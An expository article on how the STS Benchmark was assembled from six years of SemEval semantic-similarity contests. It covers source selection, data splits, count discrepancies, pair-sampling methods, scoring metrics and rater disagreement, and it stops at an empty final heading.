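# How benchmarks are built from past shared tasks, and what their scores can and cannot show

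## Shared tasks and the need for one common test

A shared task is a public contest in which teams of researchers run their systems on the same newly released test data, and the organisers score them all the same way. The format is common in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The number of shared tasks at the major NLP conferences was already growing in 2016, according to *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021), a survey of how the field runs them.

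Each contest produces a data set with test items and correct answers. When a contest has run for several years, its organisers sometimes combine selections from the yearly sets into one fixed public collection, a pooled benchmark, so that later papers can report results on the same test. One example is the STS Benchmark of 2017, which draws on six years of contests in semantic textual similarity (STS), the task of rating how close two sentences are in meaning.

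### How a shared task runs

The STS contests were part of SemEval (Semantic Evaluation), a series that began in 1998 as Senseval, with contests on word senses. Each edition now has several separate tasks, and researchers who want to run one must submit a proposal. SemEval set a deadline of 13 April 2026 for proposals for the 2027 edition. Expert reviewers judge proposals on criteria that include novelty, likely interest, the quality of the planned data, and whether other researchers can go on using the test and its scoring method once the contest is over.

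The organisers of an accepted task collect texts, have people annotate them with the right answers, and publish part of the annotated material so that teams can build their systems. They keep the rest secret until the evaluation period. SemEval's Task 3 for 2027, on how word meanings shifted between about 1880 and 2023, follows the usual calendar, with training data released in September 2026 and evaluation running from 10 to 31 January 2027. During the evaluation, teams run their systems on the test items and upload the output to a competition website, where the organisers' program scores it. In February the teams submit papers about their systems, which they also review for one another, and the organisers write a paper about the whole task. The edition ends with a workshop in the summer.

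The first STS contest moved faster. Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2012), in *SemEval-2012 Task 6*, gave each team 120 hours between downloading the test data and uploading results. Each team could submit up to three runs, or complete sets of answers, and 35 teams submitted 88 runs in total. After the deadline, the organisers published the gold scores, the human ratings they had used to mark the runs. Some systems returned "Not-a-Number" for a sentence pair, and the organisers had to ask whether to read that as a 0 or a 5.

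In 2013, after an open call, an independent committee chose STS as the shared task for *SEM, a new conference on computational semantics, and 34 teams took part. By the end of the 2014 SemEval contest, more than 60 teams had participated over three years.

### What STS measures

According to SemEval's *Semantic Textual Similarity* page for the 2017 contest, an STS system receives two sentences and returns a number from 0, for unrelated meanings, to 5, for equivalent ones. Human annotators use the same scale, with a short description for each whole number. A 4 means the sentences differ only in unimportant details, and a 3 means they roughly agree but differ in something important. Sentences that share only some details get a 2, and those that share only a topic get a 1.

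*SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the scale with sentence pairs from earlier contests. "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" score 5. "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" score 2, although they look much alike. "The black dog is running through the snow" and "A race car driver is driving his car through the mud" score 0. Several people rate each pair, and the gold score is usually the average of their ratings, so it can fall between whole numbers. In the English data of 2017, five crowd workers rated each pair.

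Two older tasks are similar to STS. Textual entailment asks whether one sentence follows from another. It has a direction, since every car is a vehicle but not every vehicle is a car, and the answer is a category, in the simplest version yes or no. Paraphrase detection has no direction, but its answer is also yes or no. STS is symmetric and graded. Semantic relatedness is also graded, but unlike STS it lets opposites score high. "Night" and "day", for example, are closely related but not very similar.

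### From two sentences to a score

Most systems learn from examples, so researchers divide their labelled data into three parts. They fit the model to the training set. They use the development set to choose between versions of the model and to adjust its hyperparameters, the settings that training does not determine. They then evaluate the final model on the test set, whose items played no part in either step. In a shared task, the organisers enforce this separation by withholding the gold scores until the deadline has passed. After that, researchers themselves have to avoid using the test set for training or tuning.

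Many systems begin by turning each sentence into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A simple method starts from word embeddings, lists of numbers which a program has learned from large amounts of text so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Adding up the lists for the words *w* of a sentence *s* gives

$$\mathbf{v}(s) = \sum_{w \in s} \mathbf{v}(w)$$

Each list then works like an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows expresses how similar the sentences are:

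$$\cos(s_1, s_2) = \frac{\mathbf{v}(s_1) \cdot \mathbf{v}(s_2)}{\lVert \mathbf{v}(s_1) \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v}(s_2) \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some researchers average the word embeddings instead of adding them, which shortens the arrow without changing its direction, so the cosine stays the same.

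The organisers' baseline, a simple system they ran for comparison, used a cruder list with one position for every word, set to 1 if the sentence contains the word and 0 if it does not. The cosine is then the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two word counts, with repeated words counted once. Ignoring capitals, the sentences about the bird and the sink have 6 and 8 different words and share 3 ("the", "is", "in"), so they score 3/√48, or 0.43. The nest pair shares 4 words out of 8 and 6 and scores 0.58. The dog and the racing driver score 0.36. The baseline therefore ranks the nest pair, which people rated 2, above the bird pair, which they rated 5.

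To mark a system over a whole test set, the organisers compute the correlation between its scores and the gold scores. Pearson correlation uses the values themselves. With gold scores *x*, system scores *y* and their means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying all of a system's scores by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change it, so a system that answers between 0 and 1 is at no disadvantage against one that answers between 0 and 5. Spearman correlation keeps only the order. It replaces every score by its rank and applies the same formula to the ranks. If there are no ties among the *n* items, this simplifies to

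$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Subtracting one of item *i*'s two ranks from the other gives $d_i$. On the three pairs above, the baseline has a Pearson correlation of 0.22 and a Spearman correlation of 0.5. (Three items are of course far too few for a real test.) Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2013), in *SEM 2013 shared task*, preferred Pearson for the contests because it takes account of how far apart the scores are as well as their order. Papers often multiply either figure by 100 and write 81.0 for 0.810.

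### Why the yearly contests did not settle comparison

New test data every year prevents teams from tuning their systems on the test items, but it makes systems from different years hard to compare. The sentences of 2012 came from news, descriptions of short videos, machine translation output and dictionary glosses. The organisers added news headlines in 2013, and *SemEval-2014 Task 10* (Agirre, Banea and colleagues, 2014) added image captions, forum posts and tweets. Student answers followed in 2015, and the English test of 2017 consisted entirely of pairs made from image captions. The average gold score also fell, from 3.5 in 2012 to 2.3 in the English data of 2017, which Cer and colleagues attribute to differences in how the organisers selected and filtered the pairs.

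The systems that the organisers reran show how much this affects the results. The figures below are Pearson correlations, computed separately for each source and then averaged, weighted by source size.

| System | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap baseline | .436 | .364 | .507 |
| TakeLab, second in 2012 | .675 | .434 | .678 |
| Best run of the year | .677 | .618 | .761 |

The baseline learns nothing and was the same each year, so its score changed only because the data changed. The best run's score also fell in 2013 and rose in 2014, staying about .25 above the baseline throughout. This doesn't show that the field made no progress, because a gain of .25 may be harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. But there is little reason to believe that systems got worse in 2013, as the bottom row alone would suggest.

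Correcting for each year's difficulty would not make the scores comparable either, because a change of data affects some systems more than others. DKPro won in 2012, narrowly ahead of TakeLab. When the organisers trained both on all the 2012 data and ran them on the 2013 test, DKPro scored .565 and TakeLab .434. TakeLab's score rose to .522 when the organisers picked the most favourable training data for each part of the test, which they could do only because they already had the answers. Rankings also differed between sources within a single year. In the 2013 results published by Agirre and colleagues, a run from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, came fourth overall. It had the highest correlation of any run on headlines (.784), but on one of the two sets of glosses it scored only .559, compared with .843 for the best run. A different mix of sources might well have changed the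 final order.

Results produced between contests were even harder to compare. The organisers published everything after each edition, and each year's test data became training data for the next. Cer and colleagues list thirteen papers from 2015 to 2017 that used STS data for research on sentence similarity and the representation of meaning. Each group could choose which years to train on and which to test on. One team in the 2014 contest built an English training set from the training and test data of 2012 and 2013, then added training data from two of the 2014 tasks.

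*One Model to Rule them all* (Bjerva, 2017), a doctoral thesis on language models that share what they learn across tasks and languages, offers another example. For a chapter on similarity between sentences in different languages, Bjerva combined the training sets of earlier contests and tested on the most recent data for each language pair. The English training data, labelled 2012–2015, came to 3,000 sentence pairs, whereas the English data that Cer and colleagues list for those four contests total 14,250 pairs. Bjerva's selection is legitimate, but another group could have used the same label for almost five times as much data. A difference between the two groups' results might then reflect the models or only the amount of training data.

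### A standard set for comparing systems

On 24 February 2017 Eneko Agirre of the University of the Basque Country, one of the organisers since the first contest, announced "a standard benchmark to compare among systems" on the participants' mailing list (Agirre 2017, *STS benchmark*). It was a selection of the English data from 2012 to 2017, already divided into training, development and test parts. Researchers were to use the test part only once, for the final system. Agirre also invited the 2017 teams to retrain one of their runs on the new training part alone and send in the results for a public leaderboard. The first scores arrived two days later, and Agirre confirmed with the team that it had used no other training data. Cer and colleagues let everyone else use any outside data that contains no human scores for the test items.

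The old results were hard to interpret, even for someone who knew them well. In a reply on the list, Ergun Biçici, a participant, gave the best English correlation of each contest from 2013 to 2017 as .618, .761, .802, .778 and .852. These figures make 2017 look like the easiest year, but Biçici's own system had its largest relative error on the 2017 data, and Biçici judged that year's English test to be harder than the earlier ones.

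Agirre wanted the benchmark to reach researchers who did not regularly enter the SemEval contest, and hoped the new methods of representing meaning they were publishing elsewhere would be tested on the same items as the 2017 teams' systems. In that year's task paper, Cer and colleagues wrote that the benchmark was meant to make results comparable across research groups and to provide a better record of the state of the art.

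## How six years of similarity data became the STS Benchmark

By early 2017, six years of contests had produced 15,709 English sentence pairs with gold scores. Cer and colleagues list 15,459 of these as training data for that year's contest, and the other 250 were its English test pairs. The organisers put 8,628 of the 15,709 pairs, or 55%, into the STS Benchmark.

The organisers picked whole sources. For example, the yearly sets contain 2,499 pairs of news headlines, and so does the benchmark. The counts match for all nine files in the benchmark, so the organisers cannot have removed individual pairs. Any repeated or badly scored pairs in those sources went into the benchmark too.

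The table below counts the pairs by year, using the organisers' names for the files.

| Year | Pairs | In the benchmark | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5,250 | 3,000 (MSRpar, MSRvid) | 2,250 (OnWN, SMTnews, SMTeuroparl) |
| 2013 | 2,250 | 750 (headlines) | 1,500 (OnWN, FNWN, SMT) |
| 2014 | 3,750 | 2,250 (headlines, deft-news, images, deft-forum) | 1,500 (OnWN, tweet-news) |
| 2015 | 3,000 | 1,875 (headlines, images, answers-forums) | 1,125 (answers-students, belief) |
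| 2016 | 1,186 | 503 (headlines, answer-answer) | 683 (post-editing, plagiarism, question-question) |
| 2017 | 273 | 250 (test pairs) | 23 (trial pairs) |
| Total | 15,709 | 8,628 | 7,081 |

### Which sources the organisers kept

The benchmark has three genres: news, captions and forums. Half of its pairs are news. MSRpar consists of sentences from online news stories, paired by Microsoft Research to study paraphrase. The headlines come from European Media Monitor, a European Commission website that automatically groups the top stories of the last four hours. A smaller file, deft-news, comes from the DEFT research project.

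The captions include MSRvid, which contains one-sentence descriptions of short videos, and the images file, which contains captions of photographs. They also include the 2017 test pairs, whose sentences come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of image captions and related sentences for research on textual entailment. The forum pairs come partly from DEFT and partly from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

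The largest group of pairs that the organisers left out, 2,494 by their own count, comes from machine translation. In most of these, one sentence is a program's translation and the other is a human translation of the same text. The second largest group is 2,250 pairs of dictionary glosses from the files OnWN and FNWN. The other excluded pairs include tweets matched with news, students' answers and short texts from research on plagiarism.

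On 11 March 2017 Ergun Biçici, the participant who had compared the difficulty of the yearly contests, asked on the mailing list why the benchmark included only a subset of the data. Agirre answered four days later that the organisers had limited it to captions, headlines and forum posts "in order to reduce the variability of genres". Systems had ranked differently on different sources in the yearly contests, so using fewer genres should make the rankings depend less on the mix of sources.

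That reason does not explain every decision. The 2016 question pairs, 209 in all, and the answer pairs from the same year both come from question-and-answer forums, but the organisers kept only the answers. The three genres are also broad. News includes both headlines and full sentences from articles, and forums include both discussion posts and answers to questions. The benchmark therefore still contains some of the variability that Agirre wanted to reduce.

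The selection probably also made the test easier. Agirre and colleagues reported that in the 2012 contest, the best correlation with human ratings on any run was .88 for the video descriptions, .73 for both MSRpar and the glosses, and .61 and .57 for the two machine-translation files. Of these five sources, the benchmark includes the video descriptions and MSRpar but neither machine-translation file. Agirre did not mention difficulty as a reason, and one year's results are limited evidence. But the organisers had named machine-translation evaluation as one of the main uses of STS, and a good benchmark score is a poor guide to how a system would perform there.

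### The Companion sets and two missing sources

The organisers published most of the remaining material separately as Companion sets. There are two, according to sileod's *sts-companion*, a copy on the data-sharing website Hugging Face. One contains the machine-translation pairs. The other contains everything else and can be used to study domain adaptation, in which researchers try to make a model trained on one kind of text work on another.

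The pairs in the two sets look quite different. In Hugging Face's *sts companion*, most machine-translation pairs score 4 or more, because both sentences translate the same original. "The questions are many" and "The questions are numerous" score 5, while "Last year he was wanted for murder" and "Last year it was sought for murder" score 3.6. Many of the human translations appear several times, each time paired with a different program's output. One, which contrasts the Iranian president Ahmadinejad with the American central banker Bernanke, appears in pairs that score 3.5, 4.75 and 5.

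Scores in the other set cover more of the scale. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the glosses "the act of moving, turning something" and "the act of removing or getting rid of something" share much of their wording but score only 0.4. A tweet that begins "At least 233 dead in Brazilian nightclub fire" scores 3.6 against the headline "Hundreds killed in Brazil nightclub fire".

Two sources are in neither the benchmark nor the Companion sets. The first is the 2013 file of 750 machine-translation pairs, which was probably left out for legal reasons. Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2013) published the sentences as *Semantic Textual Similarity (STS) 2013 Machine Translation* through the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data under its own user agreements. The texts were translations from Arabic and Chinese, made for two American research and evaluation programmes. Anyone could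 download the gold scores from the contest website, but the sentences required a licence, and Cer and colleagues call this material "restricted".

The second missing source is the 2015 file of 750 pairs of student answers. Biçici pointed out that it was absent, but Agirre did not explain why in the reply.

The benchmark has never had a single licence. Its readme and licence files, preserved in GaoangLau's *fix* (a record of changes to a later copy), set out separate terms for each source. The organisers released the gold scores under a Creative Commons licence. Researchers have to accept Microsoft's terms to use the sentences in MSRpar and MSRvid. For Stack Exchange material, they have to name each author and link to the original question, and some rows have extra fields for this purpose. Someone who copies the file without its documentation can easily lose track of these terms.

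### How the organisers divided the pairs

The organisers split the benchmark into 5,749 training pairs, 1,500 development pairs and 1,379 test pairs. Cer and colleagues give the breakdown by file.

| Genre | File | Year | Training | Development | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | MSRpar | 2012 | 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 1,500 |
| News | headlines | 2013–16 | 1,999 | 250 | 250 | 2,499 |
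| News | deft-news | 2014 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Captions | MSRvid | 2012 | 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 1,500 |
| Captions | images | 2014–15 | 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 1,500 |
| Captions | track5.en-en | 2017 | 0 | 125 | 125 | 250 |
| Forum | deft-forum | 2014 | 450 | 0 | 0 | 450 |
| Forum | answers-forums | 2015 | 0 | 375 | 0 | 375 |
| Forum | answer-answer | 2016 | 0 | 0 | 254 | 254 |
| Total | | | 5,749 | 1,500 | 1,379 | 8,628 |

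Four large files, two of news and two of captions, supply pairs to the training, development and test parts. Of the 1,379 test pairs, 1,000 come from files that also supply training pairs, so a model trained on the training part is tested mostly on similar material.

The rows of the data show roughly how the organisers made this division, because each one records the pair's file, year and number in its yearly set. In Hugging Face's *stsbenchmark sts*, a copy of the original benchmark, the training part begins with pairs from the 2012 test set of MSRvid. Their numbers run 1, 4, 5, 6, 9, 11 and so on, reaching 144 at the hundredth row. Since the benchmark includes all of MSRvid, the 44 missing pairs should be in the development and test parts. Randomly sending one pair in three to those parts would have removed about 48 of the first 144, so the organisers may well have drawn the pairs at random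 within each file. They did not keep the 2012 division, which used half of MSRvid for training and half for testing.

The organisers kept the forum files whole and used a different one for each part of the benchmark, with DEFT posts from 2014 for training, Stack Exchange answers from 2015 for development and Stack Exchange answers from 2016 for the test. They may have done this because the files are small, and splitting 254 pairs three ways would have left very few in each part. A model therefore has no training or development pairs from the file used for its forum test. Its score on those 254 pairs shows how well it handles a new source, unlike its score on headlines, which come from a source also used in training.

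The 2017 captions fall between the two. The organisers put 125 pairs in the development set and 125 in the test set, but none in the training set, so researchers can use this material to adjust a model's settings but not to train it.

The mix of genres also differs between the training and test parts. News makes up 57% of the training pairs but only 36% of the test pairs, while captions rise from 35% to 45% and forum pairs from 8% to 18%. A model fitted to the training part therefore learns mostly from news but is tested most on captions. The usual score is one correlation over all 1,379 test pairs, so a reader cannot tell from it which genres a model did worse on.

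### A misprint and a count that did not match

Cer and colleagues also print a smaller table with totals by genre, which wrongly lists 525 caption pairs in the test part. The correct figure is 625, because the breakdown by file lists 250 video pairs, 250 image pairs and 125 pairs from 2017. This figure also matches the printed totals of 3,250 for the caption row and 1,379 for the test column, whereas 525 would make them 3,150 and 1,279.

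A corrected table, with 625 caption pairs in the test set, later appeared on the mailing list, where Agirre wrote "thanks for spotting it, corrected!" The old figure remains in other places, including the readme preserved in GaoangLau's record. The error doesn't affect anyone who uses the data files, which contain 1,379 test pairs, but anyone who rebuilds the composition from the published table alone will be 100 pairs short.

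Biçici had raised a longer list of discrepancies in March. After comparing the new files with the yearly ones, Biçici reported three differences:

- 100 additional pairs in the file SMTeuroparl
- 90 missing trial pairs, which were examples that the organisers had released before the contests
- 1,530 pairs from the two sources that the organisers had left out altogether (30 of these were also trial pairs)

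The numbers can be reconciled. Biçici counted 15,648 pairs for 2012 to 2016, including trial pairs. Subtracting the 1,530 and the 90 and adding the 250 test pairs of 2017 gives 14,278. This matches the sum of the 8,628 pairs in the benchmark and the 5,650 that Biçici reports for the Companion sets. The 100 extra pairs appear only if the Companion sets have 5,750 pairs, the nominal size that Biçici's message gives before the true one. They therefore most likely came from a misstated file size, not from stray sentences in the data.

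The inventory by Cer and colleagues has a related flaw. It lists 750 pairs for each of the two machine-translation files of 2012, but Biçici counted 1,193 in one and 399 in the other. The count of 399 matches the paper on the 2012 contest by Agirre and colleagues, who explain that the file contained duplicates and had only 351 distinct pairs. With Biçici's counts, the contests produced 15,778 English pairs, excluding the trial pairs. The benchmark has 8,628 of them and the Companion sets have 5,650, which leaves exactly the 1,500 pairs from the two missing sources.

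Biçici also found a mistake in a 2012 trial file of five pairs, where the scores seemed to be in sorted order and no longer matched their sentences. The pair about the bird in the sink, which the organisers use to illustrate a score of 5, had a 0. Adding these five pairs to the 100 and the 90, Biçici put the error rate at 195 in 14,373, or 1.4%. None of the 195 is in the benchmark itself. The test that researchers have used since 2017 was complete, and the problems were in its documentation and the material around it.

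### What freezing the set gained and cost

Biçici had also asked whether the organisers would add more English data to the benchmark in future. Agirre did not discuss the counts, but replied that the benchmark was "frozen" and that the organisers did not expect to change it in the near future.

Because the data stayed the same, every score refers to the same pairs, and early and late results could appear in the same table. One team sent its scores in mid-May, almost three months after the launch. If the organisers had added a few hundred pairs in April, they would have had to ask every team to run its system again. They did have to clarify their rules during those months. A participant named Stefania had understood them to forbid word embeddings learned from outside text, which would have ruled out many methods, since the benchmark's roughly 17,000 sentences are far too few to learn good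 embeddings from. Agirre replied that outside text was "totally OK" and that the wording had been confusing.

A fixed set can also be translated into other languages. Embeddings Benchmark's *STS* lists the similarity tests in the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a large collection of tests for models that produce embeddings. The list includes the English STS Benchmark, versions in German, Korean, Romanian, Russian, Chinese and Vietnamese, and a machine-translated set in ten languages. Translators can reuse the English gold scores, as the organisers did for the Arabic and Spanish pairs of 2017, and save the cost of new annotation. The makers of the Russian version used a language model to check the translations and filtered the set, so its scores do not cover quite the same items as the original's.

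The main drawback is that nobody can repair the set without creating a different one. The original test part has 1,379 pairs, one of them a duplicate, and some of its pairs also occur in the other parts. MTEB now offers a second version, STSBenchmark.v2, on Hugging Face. Its makers removed pairs from the development and test parts if the same two sentences, in either order, occurred twice there or also appeared in another part. This left 1,485 development pairs and 1,362 test pairs, 15 and 17 fewer than before. The average gold score of the test part changed only from 2.608 to 2.606, and the effect on most models' scores is probably small. Still, results on the new version are not strictly comparable with those reported on the original since 2017, so a paper now has to state which version it used.

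The repair was also incomplete. In the training set, the pair "A man is riding a motorcycle" and "A man is riding a horse" appears twice in a row, scored 1.4 both times, and STSBenchmark.v2 still has both copies.

Freezing the benchmark also fixes its choice of texts. It will never contain kinds of writing that the organisers had not collected by 2017, and its forum part will always have 450 training pairs. The Companion sets offer only limited help. In the readme, the organisers tell researchers not to train on any other data from the STS contests, because some sentence pairs recur in several places. Read literally, that includes the Companion sets, although Cer and colleagues forbid only using the human scores of the test items.

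Biçici suggested an alternative in April 2017. By then there were close to 20,000 pairs in all languages, and each year the organisers could select a new subset with the same expected error. The test would be new each year without its difficulty varying as it had between 2012 and 2017. But the organisers would need some system to measure the expected error. If they used the best systems of each year, they would have to pick harder pairs whenever systems improved, and the scores would stay level while the systems got better. If they used one old system throughout, the difficulty would stay constant only for that system, and the 2013 results had already shown that a change of data can hurt one system much more than another.

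## How test items are selected and what each choice gives up

The organisers selected the pairs in the STS Benchmark in two stages. Each year they chose which sentences to pair and send to annotators, and in 2017 they chose which of the yearly files to keep. Both choices affect which systems score well.

### Why random pairs do not work

Two sentences taken at random from a news collection are almost always unrelated, a problem Agirre and colleagues faced when they built the first STS set in 2012. Correlation needs scores that vary, and if 245 of 250 pairs have a gold score of 0, the result depends almost entirely on the other five. Rating random pairs would also waste money. The organisers paid $0.20 for a batch of five pairs, one of which was a control pair they had already rated themselves, so five ratings of a new pair cost $0.25. If one random pair in a hundred were at all similar, each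 useful pair would cost $25.

The organisers therefore started from sources in which related sentences already come in groups. One was a video corpus with nearly 120,000 descriptions of 2,000 videos. They paired descriptions of the same video for half of their sample and descriptions of different videos for the other half. For the 2013 and 2014 headlines, they took 375 pairs a year in which both headlines came from the same news story and 375 in which they came from different stories.

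Within each group they used a program that scores the similarity of two strings of characters from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). They divided the scores into bands and drew equal numbers of pairs from each. The bands ran from 0.4 to 0.8 for the news sentences in MSRpar and from 0.5 to 0.8 for the video descriptions. In 2014, according to Agirre and colleagues, the image captions and DEFT posts all had similarities between 0.6 and 1. A pair that expressed the same idea in completely different words had little chance of being selected.

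### Selecting by shared words and by embeddings

For the 2016 contest the organisers produced about half of their candidate pairs with a measure of shared words and half with word embeddings, except for the headlines, which they still sampled by string similarity. Agirre, Banea and colleagues (2016), in *SemEval-2016 Task 1*, give the formula for shared words as

$$\mathrm{sim}(s_1, s_2) = \frac{2 \sum_{w \in s_1 \cap s_2} \log P(w)}{\sum_{w \in s_1} \log P(w) + \sum_{w \in s_2} \log P(w)}$$

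Here *P*(*w*) is the proportion of words in the source texts that are *w*. Rare words have logarithms further from zero, so sharing "nest" counts for more than sharing "the". Suppose each grammatical word, such as "the" or "in", makes up 1% of the text and each other word makes up 0.01%. With logarithms to base 10, each grammatical word counts 2 and each other word counts 4 (the minus signs cancel).

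The two sentences about birds in a nest, which people rated 2, share "they", "flew", "the" and "nest", which are worth 12 in total. All the words in the two sentences are worth 22 and 18, so the similarity is (2 × 12)/(22 + 18), or 0.60. The sentences about the bird in the sink, rated 5, share only "the", "is" and "in", and their similarity is 12/44, or 0.27. The sentences about the dog in the snow and the racing driver, rated 0, have a similarity of 12/52, or 0.23. A cut-off at 0.25 would narrowly separate the last two pairs, and a cut-off at 0.4 would discard the bird in the sink pair, the best paraphrase of the three.

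Embeddings can find that paraphrase. The organisers added up the word embeddings in each sentence and took the cosine of the two sums, as in the simple system described earlier. In a simplified example that ignores grammatical words, each embedding has only two numbers, the first for birds and the second for washing. If "bird" is (3, 0), "bathing" (0, 2) and "sink" (1, 2), the first sentence adds up to (4, 4). If "birdie" is (2, 0), "washing" (0, 3), "water" (0, 1) and "basin" (1, 1), the second adds up to (3, 5). The cosine is 32/(√32 × √34), or 0.97, although the sentences share none of these words.

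In 2016, each embedding had 300 numbers, learned from the ten million words of that year's sources. In 2017, Cer and colleagues used embeddings of 50 numbers, learned from newswire and Wikipedia, to choose all the English pairs. They had to build new pairs because SNLI's existing pairs have public entailment labels, which are strong clues to similarity.

Adding up word embeddings ignores word order. "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe" use the same words except for "with" and "in", so the cosine between their summed embeddings is close to 1. Human raters gave the pair an average similarity score of 1.8. Of the five leading English systems that Cer and colleagues examined, four scored it between 4.6 and 5.0 and one scored it 3.2.

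### Who gains from the selection method

Selecting pairs by word overlap both hurts and helps a system that relies on overlap. The system overrates the selected pairs that have similar wording but different meanings, but it avoids the errors it would have made on pairs with different wording and the same meaning, because the organisers leave those out.

The spread of the selection signal matters as well. Let *r* be the correlation between overlap and the human scores in the whole pool of candidates, and let *u* be the standard deviation of overlap in the selected pairs divided by its standard deviation in the pool. If the relation is linear and the scatter around it is even, the correlation in the selected set is

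$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

Suppose an overlap system's correlation, *r*, is .60. If the organisers keep only items within a narrow range of overlap, halving its spread, the correlation falls to .35. If they sample evenly across a wide range, increasing the spread by half, it rises to .75, although the system has not changed. A system that uses information unrelated to overlap would be much less affected, so the choice of range can change which of the two scores higher.

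In 2016, the word-overlap baseline's correlation was .83 on machine translations paired with their corrected versions and .04 on pairs of questions. Selection is probably only part of the reason for the gap, because a corrected translation naturally keeps most of the original's words.

The organisers also began to select against word overlap. For SemEval's 2015 English data, they aimed in part to pick sentence pairs that were difficult for a string-matching baseline. For the 2016 Spanish–English news pairs, they chose sentences by hand, partly to disadvantage systems that depended on shared words. They noted that earlier contests had often built their data using the same lexical features those systems relied on.

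### Five ratings and a filter

Five crowd workers rated each English pair. In 2012 the organisers removed workers whose ratings correlated below .50 with the organisers' own. In 2013 they used the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower, which hid 105 pairs with known answers among the others and stopped workers who got too many of them wrong. When the organisers used CrowdFlower again in 2014 with the same templates, the average correlation between one worker and the rest was .228. By then CrowdFlower had stopped drawing its workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The organisers then recruited workers directly on Mechanical Turk, and the correlation was .736.

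The gold score was usually the mean of the five ratings, but in 2016 Agirre and colleagues excluded workers who performed poorly and used the median of the remaining ratings. For example, ratings of 1, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 3.5 have a mean of 3.0 but a median of 3.5. The STS Benchmark includes 503 pairs from 2016, so its gold scores were not all calculated the same way.

To measure agreement, the organisers correlated each worker's ratings with the average of the others and then averaged the results. They described this figure as an upper bound for systems, but it is too low for that. A single rater makes more random errors than an average of five, so a system that predicted the average well could beat a typical rater. If all raters are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the correlation *ρ* between two raters determines both the organisers' figure *c* and the true ceiling *m*:

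$$c = \frac{2\rho}{\sqrt{1 + 3\rho}} \qquad m = \sqrt{\frac{5\rho}{1 + 4\rho}}$$

The 2014 headlines had an agreement of .794, which implies a *ρ* of about .70 and a ceiling of about .96. The table lists the organisers' figures for the benchmark files from 2013 to 2015 and the ceiling calculated from each.

| File | Year | Agreement | Ceiling for a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| headlines | 2013 | .850 | .97 |
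| headlines | 2014 | .794 | .96 |
| headlines | 2015 | .869 | .98 |
| images | 2014 | .836 | .97 |
| images | 2015 | .888 | .98 |
| deft-news | 2014 | .707 | .94 |
| deft-forum | 2014 | .586 | .90 |
| answers-forums | 2015 | .742 | .95 |

The 2015 figures cover only pairs that passed a filter. That year the organisers had workers rate 8,500 pairs, then used a program to select 3,000. The program had three goals, which the organisers called "partially conflicting": scores spread evenly over the scale, high agreement between raters, and pairs that were hard for the string-matching baseline. After filtering, agreement rose from .647 to .742 on the forum answers and from .821 to .869 on headlines. It fell slightly, from .738 to .721, on posts from a data set about people's stated beliefs, where the other goals may have outweighed agreement. The filtered figures also overstate agreement somewhat.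 Some pairs pass such a filter because their five raters happened to agree, and five new raters might agree less.

### What an average hides

The ceiling assumes that every pair has one true score and that raters miss it by accident. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, questioned this assumption. They wrote that the individual ratings behind the benchmark are not available, so they asked 15 researchers with NLP training to rate some of its development pairs again. (The organisers did publish raw annotations for 2015, so for 1,875 of the benchmark's pairs the original ratings may still be recoverable.)

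The new averages were almost the same as the old ones, but the ratings behind them varied a great deal from pair to pair.

| Pair | Old score | New mean | Standard deviation | Range | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kenya Supreme Court upholds election result" / "Kenya SC upholds election result" | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 4.5–5.0 | 3.5 |
| The man, the dog and the canoe | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.0–3.5 | 4.3 |
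| "Someone is grating a carrot" / "A woman is grating an orange food" | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5–4.5 | 0.6 |

The last column comes from a language model that Wang and colleagues trained on the benchmark. Its smallest error relative to the mean is 1.4 points, on the Kenyan headline. But every rater gave that pair at least 4.5, so the model is 14 standard deviations from the human average. On the carrot pair it is off by 1.8 points but only 1.6 standard deviations, and its score falls within the range people gave. Wang and colleagues conclude that models should predict the whole distribution of ratings, and that scoring should reward them for it. Most existing sets would need new annotation for this, whereas averages take little space to store and are easy to score against.

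Their three examples don't show how common such disagreement is. In the larger set they built, about 15,000 Chinese pairs, the standard deviation was above 0.5 for 40% of pairs, but they had looked for ambiguous sentences. In two English biomedical sets, the share was 9% and 11%.

Raters seem to disagree most in the middle of the scale. In *SHOE* (2026), a study in which people rated the similarity of human actions on objects from 0 to 4, raters mostly agreed on items at either end, but their ratings of items in between were spread over neighbouring scores. Wang and colleagues likewise associate ambiguity with scores from 1 to 3. This helps explain why the filtering goals of 2015 conflicted. Maximising agreement means removing the mid-scale pairs needed for an even spread of scores.

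### Why the average gold score fell

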